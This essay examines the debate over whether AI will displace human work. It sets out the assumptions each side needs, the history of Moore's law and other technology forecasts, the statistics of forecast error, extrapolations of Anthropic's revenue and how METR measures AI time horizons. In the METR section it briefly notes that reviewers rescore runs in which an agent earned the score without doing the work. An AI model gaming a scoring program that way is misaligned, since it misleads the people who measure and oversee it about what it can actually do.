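# Exponential Extrapolation and Scepticism about AI: The Arguments over "Just a Tool" and "Inevitable Displacement"

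## The two arguments and the assumptions each one needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Public debate about AI's effects on society often comes down to two opposing arguments. One is that AI's abilities will keep growing along their measured trend, and that machines will therefore displace human work. The other is that AI is a tool, like the spreadsheet or the electric motor, and that its effects will be limited or will take decades. Both arguments have more than one version, and critics tend to respond to the one that is easiest to answer.

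In December 2026 the strongest public systems work as agents, in which a model takes many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to finish a task with little or no human help. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Results on office work were more mixed in the spring. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives two figures from March. On GDPval, an OpenAI test built from the work of 44 occupations, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's output as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects of several days, the best system matched the human standard in about 4 percent of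 cases. Stronger models have since replaced both systems.

### Exponential growth and what a projection assumes

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every period of equal length. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If the quantity starts at x₀ and its doubling time is T, its value after time t is x₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose a system can finish one-hour tasks, and the length of task it can finish doubles every six months. After one year it can finish four-hour tasks, after two years sixteen-hour tasks, and after five years tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a working year. If it had gained one hour every six months instead, it would be able to finish eleven-hour tasks after five years. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, the doubling appears as a straight line. Extrapolation means continuing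 that line past the last data point.

An S-curve (or logistic curve) also rises almost exponentially at first, but it slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. If the imaginary system has a ceiling of 100 hours, the formula becomes 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t/T)). After one year the system stands at 3.9 hours instead of the exponential's 4, a difference too small for any real test to detect. It reaches 13.9 hours instead of 16 after two years, and 91 instead of 1,024 after five.

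Sceptics therefore often reply that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Scott Alexander accepts this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but answers that we can't tell when growth will slow just from knowing that it has a ceiling. He argues that forecasters who understand nothing about a process should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the present era of AI began in 2019, the trend has run for seven years, and the chance that it ends within the next two is 2 / (7 + 2), or 22 percent. Alexander admits that the starting date is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also applies only when forecasters are truly ignorant of the process, and people do know something about what drives the AI trend.

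The inputs to AI have had to grow exponentially too. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on the AI industry, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that halving a language model's error rate took a million times more computing power. According to the excerpt, the computing power behind leading models has grown 4.5 times a year since 2012, a pace at which a millionfold increase takes about nine years. Better algorithms have also contributed a great deal, but projecting capability still partly means projecting budgets, chips and power stations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, makes the general point that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot foresee either a breakthrough or a plateau.

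It also matters that the vertical axis measures AI systems' performance on tasks, not jobs. Usually it shows a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It may instead show a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, or a time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

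### Two versions of "just a tool"

The more sweeping version holds that AI can do little. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for unrelated technologies, and that people would think more clearly if they said "automation" and asked what each product automates. They also argue that readers tend to imagine a mind behind fluent text, and that sellers profit from the mistake. They wrote in late 2024, and since then it has become much harder to defend a flat claim that the systems are not useful. But they do expect firms to replace stable careers with gig work and good services with poor imitations, whether or not the machines can do the work well.

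The second version accepts that AI can do a lot, but holds that it will spread slowly and stay under human direction. Its best-known advocates are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make its main economic argument in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that a tool for automation has to be nearly flawless because nobody is there to catch its mistakes; nobody would put up with a spreadsheet that made up values, for example. A tool for collaboration can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, since its user supplies the judgement. Modern AI improvises, which makes it less trustworthy than older software when it works alone, but more useful as an adviser.

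Their example is the aircraft mechanic, for whom they imagine three AI products. One guides an untrained worker through each repair by helmet camera, so airlines can stop paying for expertise and the mechanic's skill loses value. A rival product suggests tests to trained mechanics, who can then take on harder faults, though veterans may face new competition from juniors. The third prepares mechanics for work on spacecraft, which hardly anyone yet does, and so makes their skill more valuable.

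This is a strong argument about what AI could be, but it is weaker as a forecast because leading firms see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge this, and they expect the market to underinvest in collaborative AI.

A tool can still have large effects. In a 2023 essay excerpted on downes.ca, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier recommends thinking of AI as a tool rather than a creature, but also acknowledges that people could design and run it badly enough to cause human extinction.

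### Two versions of displacement

Displacement means a fall in demand for human labour, in a task, a job or the whole economy, because machines do the work. The strongest argument for expecting it is that AI could differ from earlier machines, which took over particular skills and left people others to move into. A system that learns almost any cognitive work could take the new tasks too, for less than a person's wage, and firms that used it would undercut firms that did not. Many who hold this view also expect research acceleration, in which AI systems speed up the development of further AI systems. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the most detailed scenario of this.

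Most advocates of the "inevitable displacement" argument think displacement is likely unless people prevent it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *Obsolete* also belongs in this group, since its subtitle ends "and How to Stop It".

A smaller group calls displacement inevitable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that the choice between building tools and building full replacements is a false one. They infer from simultaneous inventions that technologies arrive when their prerequisites do, whoever is in charge. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and rival telephone filings reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876. They also argue that full replacements will outcompete tools,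 since a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while robots can clean many rooms without one. They think bans can only delay this. The three write for Mechanize, a company that recruits engineers to hasten full automation, which they think will be good for people. In *Life after work* (2025), they expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also have income from investments.

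The history supports less than the essay's argument requires. Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable, but not that societies cannot decline to use what inventors find. Barnett and colleagues set aside the obvious counterexamples: nuclear power because coal and gas could do the same job, and human cloning because any advantage from it would take decades to arrive. That leaves the narrower claim that people cannot hold back a technology which offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. This may well be true, but whether full automation is such a technology is in dispute. Even if societies can only delay automation, a forty-year delay would cover somebody's whole career.

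### Tasks, jobs and total employment

Both sides switch between claims about tasks, jobs and total employment. A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a financial model. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Total employment is the number of people in paid work across an economy. In Tawil's example, software might soon sort a portfolio manager's emails and build the spreadsheets, but looking after clients and coaching junior staff would be much harder to automate. Software can therefore take over some tasks without eliminating the job. Total employment can also rise while some jobs disappear, because new occupations emerge. Tawil cites an estimate that about 60 percent of people working in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

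Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. One well-known study found that GPT-4, with suitable software built around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers, but it did not find that those workers would lose their jobs.

A number can change meaning when people apply it at a different level. Tawil cites a Bloomberg report that Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel laureate in economics, thinks AI could take over or heavily assist 5 percent of jobs within a decade. The Tribune's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, cited Acemoglu for the claim that AI will replace about 5 percent of what humans do. The first claim includes jobs that AI would heavily assist, and those jobs would still exist.

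Surveys show the same sensitivity. AI researchers polled in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues treat this 69-year gap as an effect of wording, which gives readers good reason to check which of the two events a forecast is about.

### The five links

To get from a rising curve to the end of human work, the displacement argument needs five things to hold:

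1. The measured capability trend continues.
2. Gains on benchmarks carry over to real work.
3. Organisations adopt the systems.
4. Adoption lowers the demand for human labour, instead of changing or raising it.
5. Nothing people decide alters the outcome.

Only the version that calls displacement inevitable needs the last assumption. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed, and when it starts to transform society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

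The main obstacle at link 2 is reliability. If a system is right 99 percent of the time and nobody can tell which 1 percent is wrong, a person may still have to check everything. *Obsolete*, which warns against complacency, grants that the gap between automating 99.9 percent of a process and automating all of it can be vast. Current models also do not keep learning from each day's work the way an employee does.

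Link 3 concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy. Productivity gains from electrification in US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months, but signing up is much easier than rebuilding a company around a new machine. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that automation raises productivity only where machines do a task significantly more cheaply or better than people, and that the cost of integrating them can cancel out a small advantage.

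Link 4 depends on demand. If AI halves the labour in a legal brief and the price falls by half, employment in law holds steady only if clients buy twice as many briefs. Tawil doubts that firms would sue each other twice as often. The historical evidence is mixed. Finnish firms that bought industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23 percent, because they used it to make new products. In the United States, industrial robots reduced local employment and wages between 1990 and 2007.

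On link 5, Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* that the outcome depends on whether societies redirect the technology.

The table sets the versions against the links. Its middle row is a position that the usual two-sided quarrel leaves out.

| Version | 1. Trend continues | 2. Carries over to real work | 3. Organisations adopt | 4. Less demand for labour | 5. No decision matters |
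|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: AI can do little | Treats as beside the point | Denies | Accepts, and blames hype | Accepts in part: worse jobs | Denies |
| Tool: capable, slow, under human direction | Can accept | Accepts in part | Accepts, over decades | Mostly denies | Denies |
| AI creates more jobs than it removes | Can accept | Can accept | Accepts | Denies | Divided |
| Displacement likely unless prevented | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Denies |
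| Displacement inevitable | Needs it only to give a date | Accepts, in the long run | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

If the trend in link 1 continues, that establishes only link 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80 percent chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, and the chance that the first four hold is about 41 percent. So someone who is right about every data point on the curve can still be more likely wrong than right about jobs.

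The remaining probability does not go to the tool view, however. If AI capability stopped growing tomorrow, organisations would still spend years adopting the systems they already have. A case for large effects also does not have to begin with a fitted curve. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that most future economic gains will come from tasks AI cannot yet perform, so extrapolating from the tasks it can already do will understate its impact. Barnett and colleagues do not fit a curve either, and a plateau in 2027 would not refute their long-run claim. In Bender and Hanna's account, people lose good jobs even though link 2 fails, because an employer only has to believe the sales pitch.

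### The Carnegie grouping

Tawil sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three loose groups, and finds that they disagree about when AI will reliably complete many work tasks and how strong job creation will be.

The "alarmed", including Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, answer the two questions with "within five to ten years" and "weakly". They assume that capability will progress fast, that adoption will be rapid and that too few new openings will appear. These three premises together cover links 1 to 4. The "patient", including Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu, answer the first question with "more than ten years". They dispute links 1 to 3 by pointing to gaps in capability, reliability and adoption, and they expect workers to move towards supervising AI and doing work that complements it.

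The "excited", in the middle row of the table, disagree about timing but expect strong job creation. They think AI will raise demand for tasks that only people can do, leave customers with more money to spend on human services, and make new kinds of business possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Tawil classes as a market optimist, writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which is as unconditional as any of Mechanize's claims. David Autor, a conditional optimist, argues that a good outcome is possible but depends on how people use AI. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, combines arguments from two of the groups. NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There* reports that he said in October 2026 that AI is not yet good enough to destroy most jobs (a patient argument), and that firms hire more software engineers when those engineers become more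 productive (an excited one).

The grouping is more useful for the questions it raises than for its lists of names. Acemoglu and Autor are in different groups but wrote a paper together. Suleyman, whom Tawil placed among the alarmed in April, predicted in May that AI would match humans at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, and by October was endorsing Acemoglu's 5 percent, as Asianet Newsable's *Will AI Take Your Job?* (2026) points out. He may have changed his mind, but the May forecast concerned what AI can do and the October one how much human work it will replace, so a person who doubts link 3 or link 4 could hold both. Tawil also allows that the groups could be right one after another, with slow adoption for some years and then an abrupt change in either direction if a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles.

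## Moore's law and other long technology trends

Older technologies offer the best evidence on the first of the five links, that a measured trend continues, because the outcomes of their trends are known. Writers on AI turn first to Moore's law for comparison. The Indian Express, for example, uses it to introduce a chart of AI progress by METR, a research nonprofit.

### Gordon Moore's two forecasts

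In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, or chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should hold to minimise the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but it also makes a faulty chip more likely, so at any given time there is a number that makes each component cheapest. In 1965 that number was 50. Moore estimated that it had doubled roughly every year and saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten more years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

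Moore drew his line through only five points, from the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's article on the law's origins, *1965*. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that complexity then doubled nine times in ten years, rather than the ten times he had predicted. It grew about 500-fold, so his forecast was too high by a factor of two, which is remarkably good for an extrapolation from five data points.

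Moore (1975) based his second forecast, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, on the causes of growth since 1959. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", such as giving less of the surface to wiring and insulation. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking at the old pace. But designers had already used most of the wasted space, and he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

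The curve did not show this, since its latest points still lay close to the old line. Extending that line would have given a forecast of about 67 million components by 1985, whereas Moore predicted several million.

By Moore's law, most people now mean the revised rate, which held for decades. Chipmakers needed a series of new techniques to sustain it. They replaced aluminium wiring with copper, changed the insulator inside the transistor, stood the transistor on edge and eventually printed their patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. They also planned around the law, using shared roadmaps of what each new generation would need, so it was partly a target that the industry worked to meet.

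### What kept growing and what stopped

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so a processor's clock speed (the number of cycles it runs per second) rose along with its transistor count. Around 2004, engineers found that they could no longer lower the voltage with each generation, and faster chips would have run too hot. According to an article in Berkeley Lab's archive, the 2005 chip roadmap predicted processors well above 20 gigahertz by 2013. Actual processors stayed at about 3 gigahertz. The forecasters knew the technology well and had decades of data, but their prediction was about seven times too high after eight years.

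The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) dates the end of exponential growth in single-processor performance to the same period and attributes it to limits on the power efficiency of the standard type of transistor. Transistor counts, however, kept rising at the usual rate. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) describes how manufacturers responded from 2004 by putting more processor cores on each chip. Computing power per dollar also kept growing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts its growth at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, a doubling roughly every twenty months.

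So whether the exponential continued after 2004 depends on which quantity is measured. It ended for programs that could use only one core, but continued for graphics and later for AI, where programmers can split the work into thousands of parallel calculations. The same could happen with AI capabilities. One measure might keep rising after another, perhaps the one employers care about, has stalled.

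Even the growth in transistor counts became harder to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The research workforce therefore doubled about every ten years over some four decades. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the 1970s size would now need about 36 years for a doubling that takes today's workforce two years. The straight line on Moore's chart depended on exponential growth in researchers and spending, which the chart did not show. AI's inputs have been growing much faster and will reach budget limits sooner unless AI systems start to do the researchers' work.

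### Tests on dozens of technologies

Moore's law is famous because it worked, which makes it a biased sample of one. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost records for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, each covering between 10 and 39 years. They then used a method they call hindcasting, in which they fitted a rule only to data from before a chosen past date, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

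Nagy and colleagues started with six rules for forecasting costs. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but gave such poor forecasts that they dropped it. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

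The near-tie is odd at first sight, because the two laws give different accounts of where progress comes from. Moore's law ties it to the calendar and Wright's to experience. But write Wright's law as c = B·x^(−w), where c is cost and x is cumulative production, and suppose that production grows exponentially, so that x = A·e^(gt). Then

c = B·A^(−w)·e^(−wgt),

which is an exponential fall over time, just as in Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production in almost every case, so their data could hardly tell the two apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when one law misses, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

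The two laws would give different predictions only if the growth rate of production changed. If factories made the same number of solar panels every year, Wright's law predicts that prices would fall more and more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate. Anyone who extrapolates an AI trend as a function of time alone is making Moore's assumption, and the forecast may not hold if spending stops growing.

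Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treat y, the logarithm of a technology's cost, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year the log cost changes by a steady amount μ, which is negative if the technology is improving, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. The shocks do not fade, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive one year, the next year's fall begins from the higher price. An ordinary straight-line fit instead assumes that the price returns to the trend line.

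A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and continues it for τ years, and the forecast can then go wrong in two ways. The new shocks add up, which contributes a variance of τK². The estimated slope is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and since that mistake repeats every year it contributes τ²K²/m. Having to estimate K from the same few data makes matters worse by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). The expected squared error, in units of K², is therefore

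(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

When the forecast is much shorter than the record, the first term in the second bracket dominates, and the typical error grows only with the square root of τ. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For longer forecasts, the error in the estimated slope matters more, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to τ.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, using more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies. However, the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because a shock in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction the next. Beyond eleven years, progress also appeared slower than forecast, though there are few data at that range.

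This is good evidence that extrapolation can work, though the way the sample was chosen weakens it somewhat. The sample excludes 13 of the original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster halfway through one of those records could not have known to exclude that technology. The tests also used unit costs, which are easier to compare across decades than benchmark scores.

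### A short record and a long forecast

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.50 and K at 0.24, so that the cost falls by about 40 percent in a normal year. Suppose that a forecaster has five yearly changes and wants to look ten years ahead. The central forecast is a fall of e^5, or about 148-fold. The formula gives

(4/2) × (10 + 100/5) = 60,

and the square root of 60 is about 7.7. Multiplied by 0.24, that makes a typical error of 1.86 in the logarithm, which is a factor of e^1.86, or 6.4, in the cost itself. An ordinary miss could therefore leave the true fall as small as 23-fold or as large as 950-fold. A 95 percent interval runs from about 4-fold to about 5,700-fold. If the squared error is really twice what the formula gives, as it was in the tests, the typical factor rises from 6.4 to about 14.

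The same calculation for other records and horizons, again with K at 0.24, gives these typical factors of error:

| Yearly changes on record | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 30 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

Forecasts about AI usually belong near the top of this table. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fit a seven-month doubling time to data from 2019 to 2025 and project that systems in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, judged by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. With six years of data and a five-year forecast, doubt about the slope adds almost as much to the forecast's uncertainty as all future shocks. K may well also be larger for AI than it was for transistors. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied,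 those that improved fastest were also the most erratic, and DNA sequencing was the most extreme in both respects.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

A random walk with drift allows for bad luck and a misjudged slope, but it has no ceiling. The logistic curve does:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when the quantity has reached half of L, and k is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the exponential in the denominator is so large that leaving out the 1 changes almost nothing. What remains is

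f(t) ≈ L·e^(k(t − t₀)) = (L·e^(−kt₀))·e^(kt),

a pure exponential. From early data a forecaster can estimate k, and also the starting height L·e^(−kt₀). But L and t₀ appear only inside that one product, so a higher ceiling with a later inflection fits equally well. To be exact, doubling L leaves the early curve unchanged if t₀ also moves one doubling time into the future.

Suppose something stands at 1 today and doubles every year. If its ceiling is a thousand, the inflection point is about ten years away, and if the ceiling is a million, it is about twenty years away. No measurement made today could distinguish the two cases.

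The bend is also hard to detect early. The logistic curve falls short of the exponential by the share of the ceiling already reached, so it is 1 percent too low at 1 percent of the ceiling and 10 percent too low at 10 percent. If the data vary by about a quarter from year to year, as transistor costs did, the shortfall is hard to see until the quantity has passed about a quarter of its ceiling. By then the inflection point is only 1.6 doubling times away, or nineteen months in the example. With better measurements, the bend could be detected earlier, but only by a few doublings.

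Scott Alexander is therefore right that knowing a trend has a ceiling isn't enough to predict when it will level off, but an enthusiast who sees no bend in the curve can't infer that the bend is far off either. Evidence about the timing has to come from outside the curve, as it did when Moore looked at how much wasted space was left on a chip. Nobody yet has such evidence for the growth that might follow if AI speeds up AI research. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend this growth into an S-shape eventually, as they usually do in finite systems, but say it is unknown at what point the frictions will set in.

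### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Solar power is the standard example of a trend that continued when experts expected it to slow. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond. Through the 2000s and 2010s, the International Energy Agency's yearly outlooks repeatedly projected that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. In its main scenarios, the agency assumed that governments would do little beyond what they had already announced, which left out much of the feedback loop in which subsidies raised production, production cut costs and lower costs brought in new buyers.

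Experts have also been too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

Airliner speeds rose quickly for about two decades and then stopped rising. In the mid-1930s airliners cruised at roughly 300 kilometres an hour, and by the late 1950s the first big American jets flew at roughly 900. Today's airliners fly no faster than those jets, though three more triplings at the earlier pace would have brought passengers close to orbital speed by the mid-2020s. Faster flight was physically possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But air resistance climbs steeply near the speed of sound, and too few travellers would pay for the extra fuel.

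Neither outcome could have been predicted from the curve. Each step in solar power made the product cheaper and opened a larger market, while the next step in speed made tickets more expensive to save a few hours. For an AI trend, it is therefore worth asking what the next doubling will cost and who will want to pay for it.

### Anthropic's revenue and the size of the world economy

An even more extreme extrapolation used the revenue of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026, Wiblin calculated that this revenue had been growing for five and a half months at an annualised 8,400 percent, a factor of 85 a year or a doubling about every eight weeks. In May, Anthropic's run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $47 billion. Wiblin observed that the trend,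 if "naively" continued, would bring the company's revenue level with current world output in early 2028.

The arithmetic is right. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) puts world output at about $120 trillion, roughly 2,550 times the May figure. At a factor of 85 a year, growing that much takes ln 2,550 / ln 85, or 1.77 years, which gives a date of February 2028. Wiblin did not offer this as a forecast, and pointed out that the averages covered very short periods.

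The trend implied a run rate of about $300 billion by the end of October. The actual figure was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly four after five months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, down from the more than 140 percent that Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported for the second. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

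The business was still growing very fast. Between May and October the run rate grew at a rate of about 3.7 times a year, and at that rate it would equal world output in mid-2032. From the end of July to the end of October the rate was about 2.4 times a year, which would move the date to early 2035. A few months of extra data had shifted the date by four to seven years, as one would expect when the original record covered less than half a year.

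In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) use a steadier series, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. Combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. If it kept tripling every year, they calculate, frontier AI revenue would match the size of the present world economy in about six years, a figure they call very naive. They suggest that the growth may be a stack of S-curves, with ChatGPT starting one and coding agents another. On that view, future growth depends on how many more such thresholds lie ahead, which we cannot infer from past revenue.

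Some critics deny that such curves are evidence of anything. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody should project a trend without explaining what will cause it to continue. The commenter's example is Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain whose revenue has been growing at 15 percent a year and would, on that trend, exceed the size of the present US economy. The commenter says this would happen within 30 years, but at 15 percent it would take more than 60. In May, the commenter also offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026. The commenter would lose only if the run rate grew by more than half in November and December.

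The objection is sound against a projection to 100 percent of world output, but Farmer and Lafond's work is evidence against applying it to every extrapolation. Their forecasts for dozens of technologies used no causal account, and the errors grew predictably. A causal account matters most when the forecast is long compared with the record, or when there is reason to suspect that the trend is near a ceiling.

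Another commenter replies that the trend need not continue for long to matter. They argue that even $1 trillion to $3 trillion of yearly AI revenue, if still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence of a system that can do most of what people do. Anthropic alone would reach $1 trillion in the autumn of 2028 at its May-to-October pace, or about a year later at the slower pace since July.

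## METR's time-horizon trend

The most widely cited extrapolation in AI is based on a chart by METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own. The chart plots the length of software task that each leading system can complete against the system's release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which in March 2025 implied that task length was doubling about every seven months. Task length has no upper limit, so it can show exponential growth for longer than an ordinary benchmark score, which can't exceed 100 percent.

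### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in early 2026, is a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation uses these tasks to calculate a single number for each AI system.

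METR first measures how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically made about four attempts at a task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks without valid timings.

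An AI agent then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and output. Reviewers look for and rescore runs in which the agent earned the score without doing the work.

METR next fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. It has the same S-shape as growth that levels off at a ceiling, but here it describes how success falls as tasks get longer, and it implies nothing about where progress will stop. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, then

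ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80 percent chance of success, the left-hand side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β).

The 50 and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those values imply a β of about 0.4, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. Success therefore falls gradually, with no sharp drop at the horizon. The model would succeed about 60 percent of the time on tasks half as long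 as its 50 percent horizon, and about 40 percent of the time on tasks twice as long. Following the same curve up to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption.

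A two-hour horizon means that an AI agent is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

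### The published record

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the milestones in round numbers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

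How fast this growth looks depends on the starting year and on the tasks. METR has published doubling times for both its original 170 tasks and Time Horizon 1.1:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days |

The first row shows the trend that METR describes as doubling about every seven months, though 196 days is closer to six and a half. The two columns agree there partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR explains that this change came from new estimates for existing models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ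 slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the measured doubling time depends partly on which tasks are used.

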